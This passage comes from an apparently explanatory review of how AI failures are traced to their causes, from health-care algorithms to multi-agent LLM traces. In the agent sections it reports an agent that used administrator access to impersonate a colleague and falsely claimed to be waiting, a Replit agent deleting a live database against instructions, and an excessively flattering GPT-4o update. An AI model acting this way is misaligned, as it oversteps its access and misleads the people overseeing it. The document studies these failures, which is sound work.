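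*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (February 2026) says that medical device manufacturers in the EU will have to report adverse events once the relevant part of EUDAMED, a shared European database, is in use. It also found that existing reports vary widely in detail, both between countries and from one report to the next.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs of an AI agent's actions, documentation of how they built it and information about the tools it used, and give investigators access on request. With these records, an investigator could check whether an agent misunderstood a sound instruction or correctly pursued a badly chosen goal. The classification would still require judgement. Ezell and colleagues note that if the reward, the training signal that defines success for a model, is misspecified, an analyst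 could attribute the problem to the system, its context of use, or both. They advise choosing the category that best helps identify a remedy.

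## Experiments that change one part and observe the failure

A *repair test* involves changing only one part of a system and checking whether the failure goes away. Uber's software changes after the crash in Tempe were not a repair test, because the company changed several parts.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) informally defines cause in a way that fits this method. X causes Y when at least two different interventions on X lead to different probabilities of Y. Suppose a hospital trains its patient-ranking model once to predict emergency admissions and once to predict nurses' assessments, using the same records and code. If the second ranking misses far fewer sick people, the choice of target variable caused much of the failure. An engineer answering a survey may also blame the target, but she has seen the system with only one target and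 has to guess how the other would have performed.

Changing one part and observing the failure does not establish who made a mistake or when. The change can also compensate for a fault in another part, as when engineers wrote new software for a spacecraft whose solar panel had broken.

### Replacing the target variable in a health-care algorithm

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, scores and target variable, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

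The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

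The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Checking the model against its specification would therefore have revealed little wrong. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to patients' experiences with doctors.

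Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
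| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but replaced the cost target with an index combining health and cost. The difference fell by 84%, to 7,758.

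This is strong evidence of a formulation fault. If a coding error or an unrepresentative sample had caused most of the disparity, the disparity should have remained after the change, because the new model kept the same code and sample. The gap in spending also explains how the old target caused the disparity. The remaining 16% could come from other faults or from the cost component that the index retained.

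The study's figures of 14.1% and 26.7% show the effect of the target. Another often-quoted pair, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the study's funder, NIHCM, explains that the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.

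The 84% figure may somewhat overstate how well the repair worked. It counts chronic conditions, and the new index was partly designed to predict them, so some improvement on that measure was likely. Using this measure also assumes that the programme exists to help the sickest people. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that one of its goals was to reduce costs, which made cost a reasonable target. They judged the algorithm by its stated goal of identifying complex health needs, but if the only goal had been to find expensive patients, there would have been no failure to repair.

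Later researchers have returned to the case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for comparing possible targets using a small sample, here 1,024 patient records split equally by race. The method favoured chronic conditions over total cost, in agreement with the 2019 result. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* instead examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients the algorithm identifies.

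Removing some of a model's inputs can reduce the damage from a bad target. In the hospital's ranking, distance from a hospital helps predict emergency admissions. If the team removes distance from the inputs, the model can no longer use it to push rural patients down the list, even though the target is still admissions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) similarly addresses biased labels by building the model's inputs from expert-defined criteria. An investigator who saw such a repair succeed might blame the inputs, when the original fault was in the target.

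### Changing the target in a model of heart disease

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows experimentally that changing a model's target can reverse its ranking of patients. The models in the study read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms of the syndrome, such as a heart attack from a blocked artery, usually change the ECG, but another form, unstable angina, can leave it normal.

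Doctors confirm these diagnoses with an invasive test that they give only to selected patients. Schubert and colleagues trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing where every patient had had the test. They used the same training procedure each time and changed only the diagnosis to predict. They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits at another hospital by people who had not had the test, and checked who died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days.

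They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has an event than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The model trained on blocked arteries reached 0.709, and the one trained on acute coronary syndrome as a whole reached 0.517. The unstable angina model had an AUC of 0.310, much worse than chance. An event occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it rated lowest, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated highest.

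The explanation is how doctors choose whom to test. Suppose 10% of patients have unstable angina, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 80% of those with angina, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the others. Among patients with abnormal ECGs, they test 90%, with or without angina.

| ECG | Angina among tested patients | Angina among untested patients |
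|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 2.3% |
| Abnormal | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a sign of angina, but the opposite is true among untested patients. Evaluating the model on more tested patients would not reveal this. The angina model scored 0.618 on held-out patients from Chongqing, which is weak but better than chance.

The result is harder to assign to one fault than the cost algorithm's. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, the ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and the target included disease that the ECG could not show. The two faults caused the reversal jointly, as in the invented calculation for the hospital's ranking. Restricting the target to detectable disease fixed the simulated model, which points to a bad target. But giving each training case a weight based on its true chance of being tested also fixed it,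 which points to a bad sample, because the weighting corrects the sample without changing the target.

In practice, nobody knows those true chances, because they depend on symptoms and other information that the model never receives. Weights based only on the ECG did not prevent the reversal. Developers can therefore change the target more easily than they can correct the sample, but the ease of a repair doesn't show which fault came first.

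### Repairing the components of a captioning system

Engineers can also run repair tests on a system's parts before they know how to improve them. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid people online to do the repairs by hand. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs using three components:

- The *visual detector* lists words for what it finds in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
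- The *language model* turns those words into as many as 500 possible captions, without access to the image.
- The *reranker* compares the captions with the image and chooses one.

For each of 1,000 images, workers corrected one component's output. They added words to the detector's list or removed them, deleted captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had workers rate the final caption.

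| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers knew it well but wrongly expected work on the detector to help more than work on the reranker. Their mistake is a good reason to be careful with interviews in which engineers name the main cause of a failure.

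Some repairs did nothing or made the caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. In another image, the detector correctly listed a horse both before and after the repair, but the language model produced no caption that described the unusual scene. Correcting the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven images that could be chance. Still, the individual cases show that one component can improve without improving the caption.

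A researcher who repaired only the detector in the teddy-bear case would conclude that the detector was not at fault, although it had made a mistake. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing repairs together as well as one at a time. Over the whole set of images, the gains from the three separate repairs add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything, so most of the benefit did not depend on combining repairs.

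The reranker's large gain doesn't mean that most errors began there, because the reranker acts last and a person who takes over its job can avoid earlier mistakes by choosing a caption that happens to leave them out. Classifications of incident reports have the same bias towards the cause nearest the harm. A person can't always avoid earlier mistakes this way, since most workers found no suitable caption among the ten for 19.2% of the images.

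All of these repairs kept the original task, so the experiment compares possible implementation faults with one another. Suppose a blind user needs to know whether a traffic light is red, and the system writes "a busy street with cars". A worker might well rate that caption satisfactory, but even perfect components would not help the user, because the designers would have chosen the wrong measure of success.

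Researchers have since begun to make similar interventions on language-model agents, whose many steps raise the same difficulty of errors that spread.

### Training the same model fifty times

Both kinds of repair assume that rebuilding a system without changing anything would give the same result, but for many learned systems it doesn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

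Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. At the start of an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. The training data cannot decide between them, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

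D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 models with the same data, code and target, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines a model's starting values and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They then gave the models a *stress test*, which checks behaviour the standard test does not cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A model's score on the standard test did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated images.

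Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random starting values, differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

The random seed explains the differences between the 50 models, but not why they all did so badly on pixelated images. Their average accuracy fell by 56 points, and even an unusually good seed would have recovered only a few points. A larger model pretrained on far more images averaged 55.5% on the same test, so choices about the model and its data mattered much more here than chance.

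Repeated training also helps to separate chance failures from deeper faults. If a failure appears with some seeds and not others, the target and the data did not make it inevitable. A failure shared by very different models suggests a problem with what they learned from. For example, Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models with different designs to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. All three did worse than chance at identifying untested patients who went on to have serious heart problems.

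This also affects how researchers should run other repair tests. Suppose the hospital retrains its ranking on a better target and the new version misses fewer rural patients. If the hospital trained each version only once, the improvement might come from a more favorable random seed. To rule that out, it would have to train both versions several times and compare the averages. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the cost algorithm's result, because the effect was large and appeared in two datasets.

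### Whether underspecification is a specification error

Suppose a clinic buys an eye-disease model that fails on images from the clinic's cameras, but the same training process with a different random seed would have produced a model that worked. The target variable was right and the code had no bugs. One could reasonably call this a specification error, a testing failure or something separate from both.

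The failure fits the definition of a specification error if the developers asked only for high accuracy on images like those in the training data. The model met that requirement and still failed its purpose. D'Amour and colleagues' proposed remedy, adding criteria for choosing among models that score equally well, supports this view. Their experiments suggest that such criteria need not reduce accuracy. A model for predicting kidney injury, for instance, performed just as well on the standard test after they removed information about the time of day, which reflects hospital routines as well as patients' health.

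If the developers specified that the model must work on every camera the clinics use, but nobody tested it on those cameras, the specification was sound and the testing was at fault. But testing cannot be the whole explanation, because after a test rejects a bad model, someone still has to change the training process or try more seeds until a good one appears.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures where the training data conflict with the intended use, such as a skin-cancer model that relies on ink marks doctors have drawn around suspicious spots. In those cases, the model that scores best on the training data has to be wrong for the clinic. With underspecification, a suitable model may exist, but nothing in the training process favors it. The distinction is useful to engineers because the remedies differ, but it doesn't create a third category alongside specification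 and implementation. Most cases of underspecification seem best classed as specification errors, unless the missing requirement was written down and ignored.

Whether they are faults of problem formulation is less certain. Formulation includes deciding what counts as success, so a team that never considered other cameras formulated the problem incompletely. But the team chose the right thing to predict, and nobody could have found the fault by examining the target variable. A researcher who counts such cases as formulation failures should report them separately from cases where the target was wrong.

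### What successful repairs leave out

Repair tests give better evidence about individual systems than any other design, but researchers choose which systems to test. They need access to the data, permission to change the system and an idea of what to change. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace the cost target because the hospital had detailed health records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts aims like theirs, which are hard to measure only for practical reasons, with aims that nobody can observe, such as whether a person has committed crimes that the police never recorded. A policing model trained on arrests may have a worse target than the cost algorithm, but no one can retrain it on true offending to find out.

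Researchers can sometimes detect a wrong target without having a better one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether a finished model predicts its intended outcome better than something it should not predict, such as a sensitive attribute. Because the test does not change the model, it cannot measure how much harm a different target would have prevented.

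Manually repairing components works only if a system has separate parts whose outputs people can read and correct, as the captioning system did.

Repairing one system also does not show how common its fault is. Cost prediction was common when Obermeyer and colleagues wrote. They cite an evaluation that judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by their cost predictions, and an industry estimate that such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year. One repair test may therefore reveal a fault that affects many people. But this test concerns one choice of target in one industry, and the researchers studied it partly because they could measure the consequences.

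The published experiments are not a random sample of failures. An engineer who reconnects a laboratory data feed and sees a patient ranking recover has also run a repair test, but she has little reason to publish the result.

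## Studies of failures in language-model agents

A language-model agent leaves a *trace*, a log of its messages, the tools it called and their results. Researchers can read the trace of every failed run, even if no one complained, so they avoid some of the selection bias in bug reports and press coverage. But a trace begins when the agent receives its task and rarely shows why someone set it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The request was clear and the agent failed to carry it out, which suggests an implementation fault.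 An investigator could also call it a specification error if nobody had told the agent not to change user accounts.

### Building a taxonomy from traces

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents divide up the work. In ChatDev, for example, agents play the designers, programmers and testers of a software company. The researchers read more than 150 traces from five such systems, each working on tasks it was meant to handle. They classified the failures by open coding and stopped when further traces produced no new kinds. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories.

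Three annotators then tested how consistently they applied the modes by labelling five new traces in each of three rounds. Cohen's kappa was 0.24 in the first round. They discussed their differences and rewrote, merged and split the definitions, then scored 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two rounds. The published kappa of 0.88 equals the average of those two scores, so it appears to come from ten traces, labelled by people who had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements. This is good evidence that trained annotators can apply the same definitions consistently. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to build the taxonomy.

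A language model did most of the labelling behind the published percentages, which cover just over 200 traces in the April 2025 version of the paper and 1,642 in the October version. For the April version, the researchers compared the model's labels with the annotators' labels from the third round, which had only five traces. About 83% of the failure modes the model reported were correct, and it found 77% of those the annotators had found.

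### From "specification issues" to "system design issues"

The April version called its first category "specification issues" and attributed 41.8% of the labelled failures to it. Writers often quote that figure as the share of agent failures caused by bad specifications. In October the researchers renamed the category "system design issues" and put its share at 44.2%. The last column of the table below was not part of their work.

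| Failure mode | April | October | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task | 11.0% | 11.8% | Implementation, if the instruction was clear |
| Disobeying the agent's role | 0.5% | 1.5% | Implementation, if the role was clear |
| Repeating steps | 17.1% | 15.7% | Either |
| Losing earlier context | 3.3% | 2.8% | Mostly implementation |
| Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% | Specification, if nobody stated when to stop |
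| Whole category | 41.8% | 44.2% | |

The new name describes the contents better. In April, Cemri and colleagues already defined the category as failures arising from system design decisions as well as from poor or ambiguous prompts. An agent can disobey a task only if someone has given it one, and they list four possible reasons for disobedience: poorly designed roles and division of work, a poor prompt from the user, a model that can't understand the instructions, and a model that understands but doesn't follow them. Only the poor prompt is plainly a specification error, though badly designed roles may be one too.

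Repeated steps and failures to notice that a task was finished make up 28.1% of the October labels. If bad instructions caused all of these failures and no others, specification errors would account for 28% of labelled failures. If the agents had clear instructions throughout, the share would be close to zero. The share could also exceed 28%, because some of the instructions that agents disobeyed may have been ambiguous.

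The category also excludes a failure mode that may point to incomplete instructions. In 11.7% of the April labels, an agent acted on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. The researchers classed this as "inter-agent misalignment" because it concerns how agents communicate, but agents mostly need clarification when their instructions are incomplete.

All these percentages are shares of labels, and one run can have several labels. The October version also reports failure modes in successful runs, so a labelled behaviour did not necessarily cause a failure.

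One example separates an unclear request from a disobeyed one. A user asked ChatDev for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. The researchers then explicitly asked for a game without a fixed word bank that chose a new word each day. ChatDev used a fixed list again and introduced new errors. Because clarifying the request did not fix the failure, the original wording was probably not the main cause. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the system interprets specifications, but the model's own limits could explain it equally well.

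None of the 14 failure modes can be used to identify a badly formulated problem, because the researchers took the tasks as given and defined failure as not achieving the tasks' objectives. They would have counted an agent's competently written game as a success even if nobody wanted to play it.

Other researchers have reused the percentages without these qualifications. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 paper on using agents to investigate faults, presents 44.2% as the rate of system design issues in its own agents' runs. But this total and the paper's figures for disobeying the task and the role are identical to those in Cemri and colleagues' October version. The paper then says its design eliminates all of these failures. *Maat* (2026), which proposes a way to govern groups of agents, however, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they differ between revisions.

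### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also changed ChatDev's design while keeping the same model, GPT-4o, and the same user requests. The share of programs that ChatDev completed correctly rose from 25.0% to 34.4% when the agents had clearer instructions about their roles. In a separate test, it rose to 40.6% when they added a step that checked each program against the task's overall aims.

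These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 programs. If each version made one attempt at 32 programs, the larger gain is only five programs. Treating the runs as independent gives this 95% confidence interval:

15.6 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.25 × 0.75/32 + 0.406 × 0.594/32) ≈ 15.6 ± 22.7 percentage points

The true effect could then range from a small loss to a very large gain. Comparing the versions program by program might narrow the interval.

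Clarifying roles repairs the specification, so the first gain suggests that some failures began there. The second gain is harder to interpret because a final check can catch mistakes from any earlier stage, as with the last step of the captioning system. Neither change came close to fixing ChatDev, which still failed on about six programs in ten with the extra check. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and a stronger model might benefit less from either change.

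### Finding the decisive step

MAST gives a run one or more labels but does not identify the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for identifying that step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 come from systems that an algorithm generated, each for a single question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that engineers designed by hand.

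For each run, annotators named the agent responsible and the *decisive error*. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive when

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. This resembles a repair test, but the annotators worked from the logs and judged what a correction would have achieved. Three experts spent 84 hours on the task. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these cases by discussion.

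Zhang and colleagues' definition of a cause excludes everything before the first step. If the user asked for the wrong thing, or a designer gave the agents a plan that could not work, the annotators still had to blame an agent. Who&When therefore cannot measure how often failures begin in problem formulation.

The researchers tested whether a language model could reproduce the annotators' answers. The table averages their results over both kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

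| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Reading the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Reading one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing half of the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The two headline results, 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. The best method for naming the agent did worse than chance at finding the step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that naming the agent is much easier because a run involves only four to six agents on average. In that paper's test, GPT-4o received the whole log at once and named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One runs and the right step in 6.9%.

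The methods did better on overall patterns. For Magentic-One, all three agreed with the annotators about which agent made the most decisive errors. A judge that is often wrong about individual runs might therefore still give a useful estimate of how often each kind of cause occurs, provided its mistakes don't favour one kind.

### Newer scores and what they measure

Later methods score much higher. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, after removing irrelevant parts of the log. *BLADE* (2026) reaches 66.8% and 57.6%, averaged over five sets of runs. In *ReCast* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the internal signals of another language model and improved on the best earlier method they tested by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

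Some of the progress reflects easier tests. Natural failures are slow to label, so researchers also insert errors into runs and record where they put them. The sets behind *BLADE*'s averages include such runs, and the simple method of reading the whole log at once found the right step in 52.0% of cases on those sets. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When that uses inserted errors, because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

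*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains how a method can score well on those runs without tracing any causes. It trained a simple classifier whose only input was the words in a single step. In one system, where every run had 30 steps and one inserted error, the classifier found the error in all 311 runs. It relied heavily on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Without the agent's written reasoning, the classifier's accuracy fell to 21.2%. The inserted errors evidently changed the style of the reasoning, and an engineer cannot count on such a change when a real agent fails.

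If most of the labelled errors in a benchmark fall near the start, a method that always guesses an early step will do fairly well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as a gain over guesses based on position alone.

### Whether a run has one decisive step

Even a perfect score would show only that a method agrees with the annotators. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about how the agents should have approached the task. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept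 its decision to write code.

The experts probably disagreed more because In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidance on what to look for. Annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) practised together on shared examples before looking for the earliest step at which the trace supported a correction. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases. They agreed less well when classifying the main kind of failure into four categories derived from MAST, with a kappa of 0.62. MAST's own kappa of 0.88 measured agreement on whether each failure mode was present, which doesn't require choosing a main one.

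Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from the Who&When benchmark, and identify the step where each fault was introduced. In 37 of the 88, Claude chose an earlier step than the benchmark's annotators did. Both can be right, because an early mistake may do lasting damage only when a later agent misses the chance to correct it. In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

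Unlike Who&When, this scheme has a code for failures caused by a brief that was defective from the start in a way the agent could not have known. Wang and colleagues placed 13 of the 95 faults (14%) in the opening phase, when a system sets its goals, limits and permissions. This share is not an estimate of how many briefs were defective, because ten of the 13 faults concerned coordination between agents, such as how one delegated work to another, which can go wrong even when the brief is sound.

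They also found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in at least 21 of these runs. The finding comes from a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The crash may not have caused every one of these failures, since some runs could already have been unrecoverable. But a benchmark that must attribute each failure to an agent cannot record a fault that belongs to no agent.

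### What investigators of real incidents need

These traces all come from test tasks, whereas Paul and Nandy classified 150 incidents in working systems. When an agent causes harm in use, outside investigators usually have no trace to examine. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of such incidents into three groups. The examples in the table come from their paper, which does not itself separate specification from implementation.

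| Group | What it covers | Possible specification error | Possible implementation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the code around the model | Feedback that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones | Code that hides some error messages from the agent |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | A request for a "concise" summary, with no length | A usage limit that blocks access to a customer's orders |
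| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | None | An agent that misunderstands a clear request |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but Ezell and colleagues hold that they arise from system and contextual factors. An investigator can see from the log that an agent misunderstood a request, but also needs documents from the developer to learn whether training made the misunderstanding likely. Even those documents may not be enough. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination.

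The framework is a guide for investigators and supplies no counts, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events from 2022 to September 2026. Each record must have a source and a supporting quotation. The registry also has fields for who or what acted, how independently the agent was working, what it could do, what triggered the event and which safeguards existed. Any field the source doesn't cover is marked as unknown.

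| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the records, 336 involved actions by agents built on generative models, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% figure is not a failure rate, because it depends on how many researchers publish demonstrations. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

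The 92 failures without an attacker are the most relevant to where failures begin. They include agents that ran destructive commands or published material without permission. But the registry has no field for whether the agent's goal was the right one. It sorts records by ten mechanisms from a list of security risks, and none describes an agent that correctly carries out a mistaken instruction. Its rules also exclude conventional models that rank people or decide their eligibility, so the hospital's patient ranking would not qualify.

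In one of the best-documented cases, from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The instructions were sound, but someone had also decided what the agent could delete, and an investigator might consider that decision the more serious fault. The registry can't be used to determine which fault was more serious, because the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records.

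## How far the answer depends on sampling and coding

Researchers can disagree about where failures begin because they collected different cases or coded similar cases by different rules. The table shows how eleven of the studies collected and coded their cases. A dash means there is no kappa to compare.

| Study | Unit counted | How cases enter | Who assigns the cause | Several causes allowed? | Kappa | Leading origin |
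|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Incident | Chosen as instructive examples | HSE | No | – | Specification (44%) |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | Person | Contacts and referrals | Researchers, from interviews | Yes | – | Physical-world brittleness (55%) |
| Kalinowski and colleagues | Person | Volunteers for a survey | One researcher, from written answers | No | – | Understanding the problem |
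| Chappidi and Singh (survey) | Project | Volunteers for a survey | Respondents' accounts | Yes | – | Development problems (14 of 17) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Bug report or request | Users file it | Mostly a language model | No | 0.76 | Missing feature (24%) |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Incident | Engineers rate it severe | Researchers, from summaries | No | 0.89 | Software that runs the model (60%) |
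| Gao and colleagues | Incident | Mostly press reports | Two researchers | Yes | 0.71 | Unreliable or fragile model (50%) |
| Chen, Teng and colleagues | Recall | A company recalls a device | The company | No | – | Software design (42%) |
| NTSB | Accident | A fatal crash | Official investigators | Yes | – | Operator's inattention |
| Cemri and colleagues | Label on a trace | Runs on test tasks | Mostly a language model | Yes | 0.88 | System design issues (44%) |
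| Obermeyer and colleagues | System | Researchers had access to it | Retraining with a new target | One change tested | – | Target variable (84% of a disparity) |

The percentages are shares of different things, and the lists of possible causes also differ. Zhao, Ranganathan, Gao and Cemri, each with colleagues, used lists with no entry for a wrong target variable, so it could not have ranked first however many cases they collected. Kalinowski and colleagues instead let survey respondents answer in their own words.

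Planning faults tend to rank first when the cases are recollections or examples chosen to teach a lesson, and faulty components tend to when the cases start with an alarm or a bug report. Both patterns could reflect the sampling, but testing that would require an independent audit of the same systems. The effect of coding is easier to test, because anyone can apply two coding rules to the same published cases.

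### Recoding two breakdowns

Under a narrow rule, a failure counts as a formulation failure only if the aim or the target variable was wrong. A broad rule also counts missing requirements, unsuitable data and poor knowledge of the field.

For the agent traces, the April 2025 version of MAST gives enough detail to apply both the narrow and the broad rule. Under the narrow rule, the share of failures that count as problem formulation is zero, because the researchers took every task as given. The two failure modes that best fit the broad rule are not recognising when to stop and acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. A more generous coder could also count the whole category which that version calls "specification issues".

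9.8% + 11.7% = 21.5%

41.8% + 11.7% = 53.5%

Even the lower figure assumes that missing instructions caused both kinds of failure.

The data cascades are harder to recode. At least two of the 53 interviewees described a wrong aim or target. One had trained a model on insurers' flawed decisions, and the other had misjudged whom a writing tool was for. If such faults occur only within the type called inadequate domain expertise, at most 23 people described one. The broad rule includes both that type and physical-world brittleness, which 29 people described. The published shares don't show how many people described both, so the total could be anywhere from 29 to all 49 who had experienced a cascade.

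| Breakdown | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent failures (share of labels) | 0% | 21.5% to 53.5% |
| Data cascades (share of people) | 4% to 43% | 55% to 92% |

For the cascades, the coding rule determines whether a majority described a formulation problem. Whatever the missing details turn out to be, a majority did under the broad rule but not under the narrow one. The narrow rule is the better test of the claim that builders set the wrong problem. Missing requirements and unsuitable data matter too, but a researcher who includes them should report them separately, since many arise after a team has chosen a sensible task.

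Other breakdowns of failure causes are too coarse to recode usefully. Of the 162 recalls of AI medical devices, a wrong target could have caused any of the 68 attributed to software design, the 13 attributed to device design and the 37 still under investigation. The share caused by a wrong target could therefore be anywhere from zero to 73% (118 recalls). RAND's leadership category is also too coarse, because it combines misunderstood goals with short deadlines.

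Writers sometimes recode a study without telling their readers. In *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, Hayes attributes the headline figure to MAST. The subtitle refers to "specification and coordination problems", so the 79% probably includes failures of communication between agents. Hayes also describes the traces as production failures, although they came from test tasks.

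A label can also depend on whose aim the coder has in mind. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with a taxonomy for agents that act for different people, and finds that some acts are failures for one person but faithful service to another. For example, a seller's agent might not tell a buyer's agent the lowest price the seller would take. If the agents shared a goal, a coder would mark this as withholding information, but here the agent is doing what the seller wants.

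### One symptom, several causes

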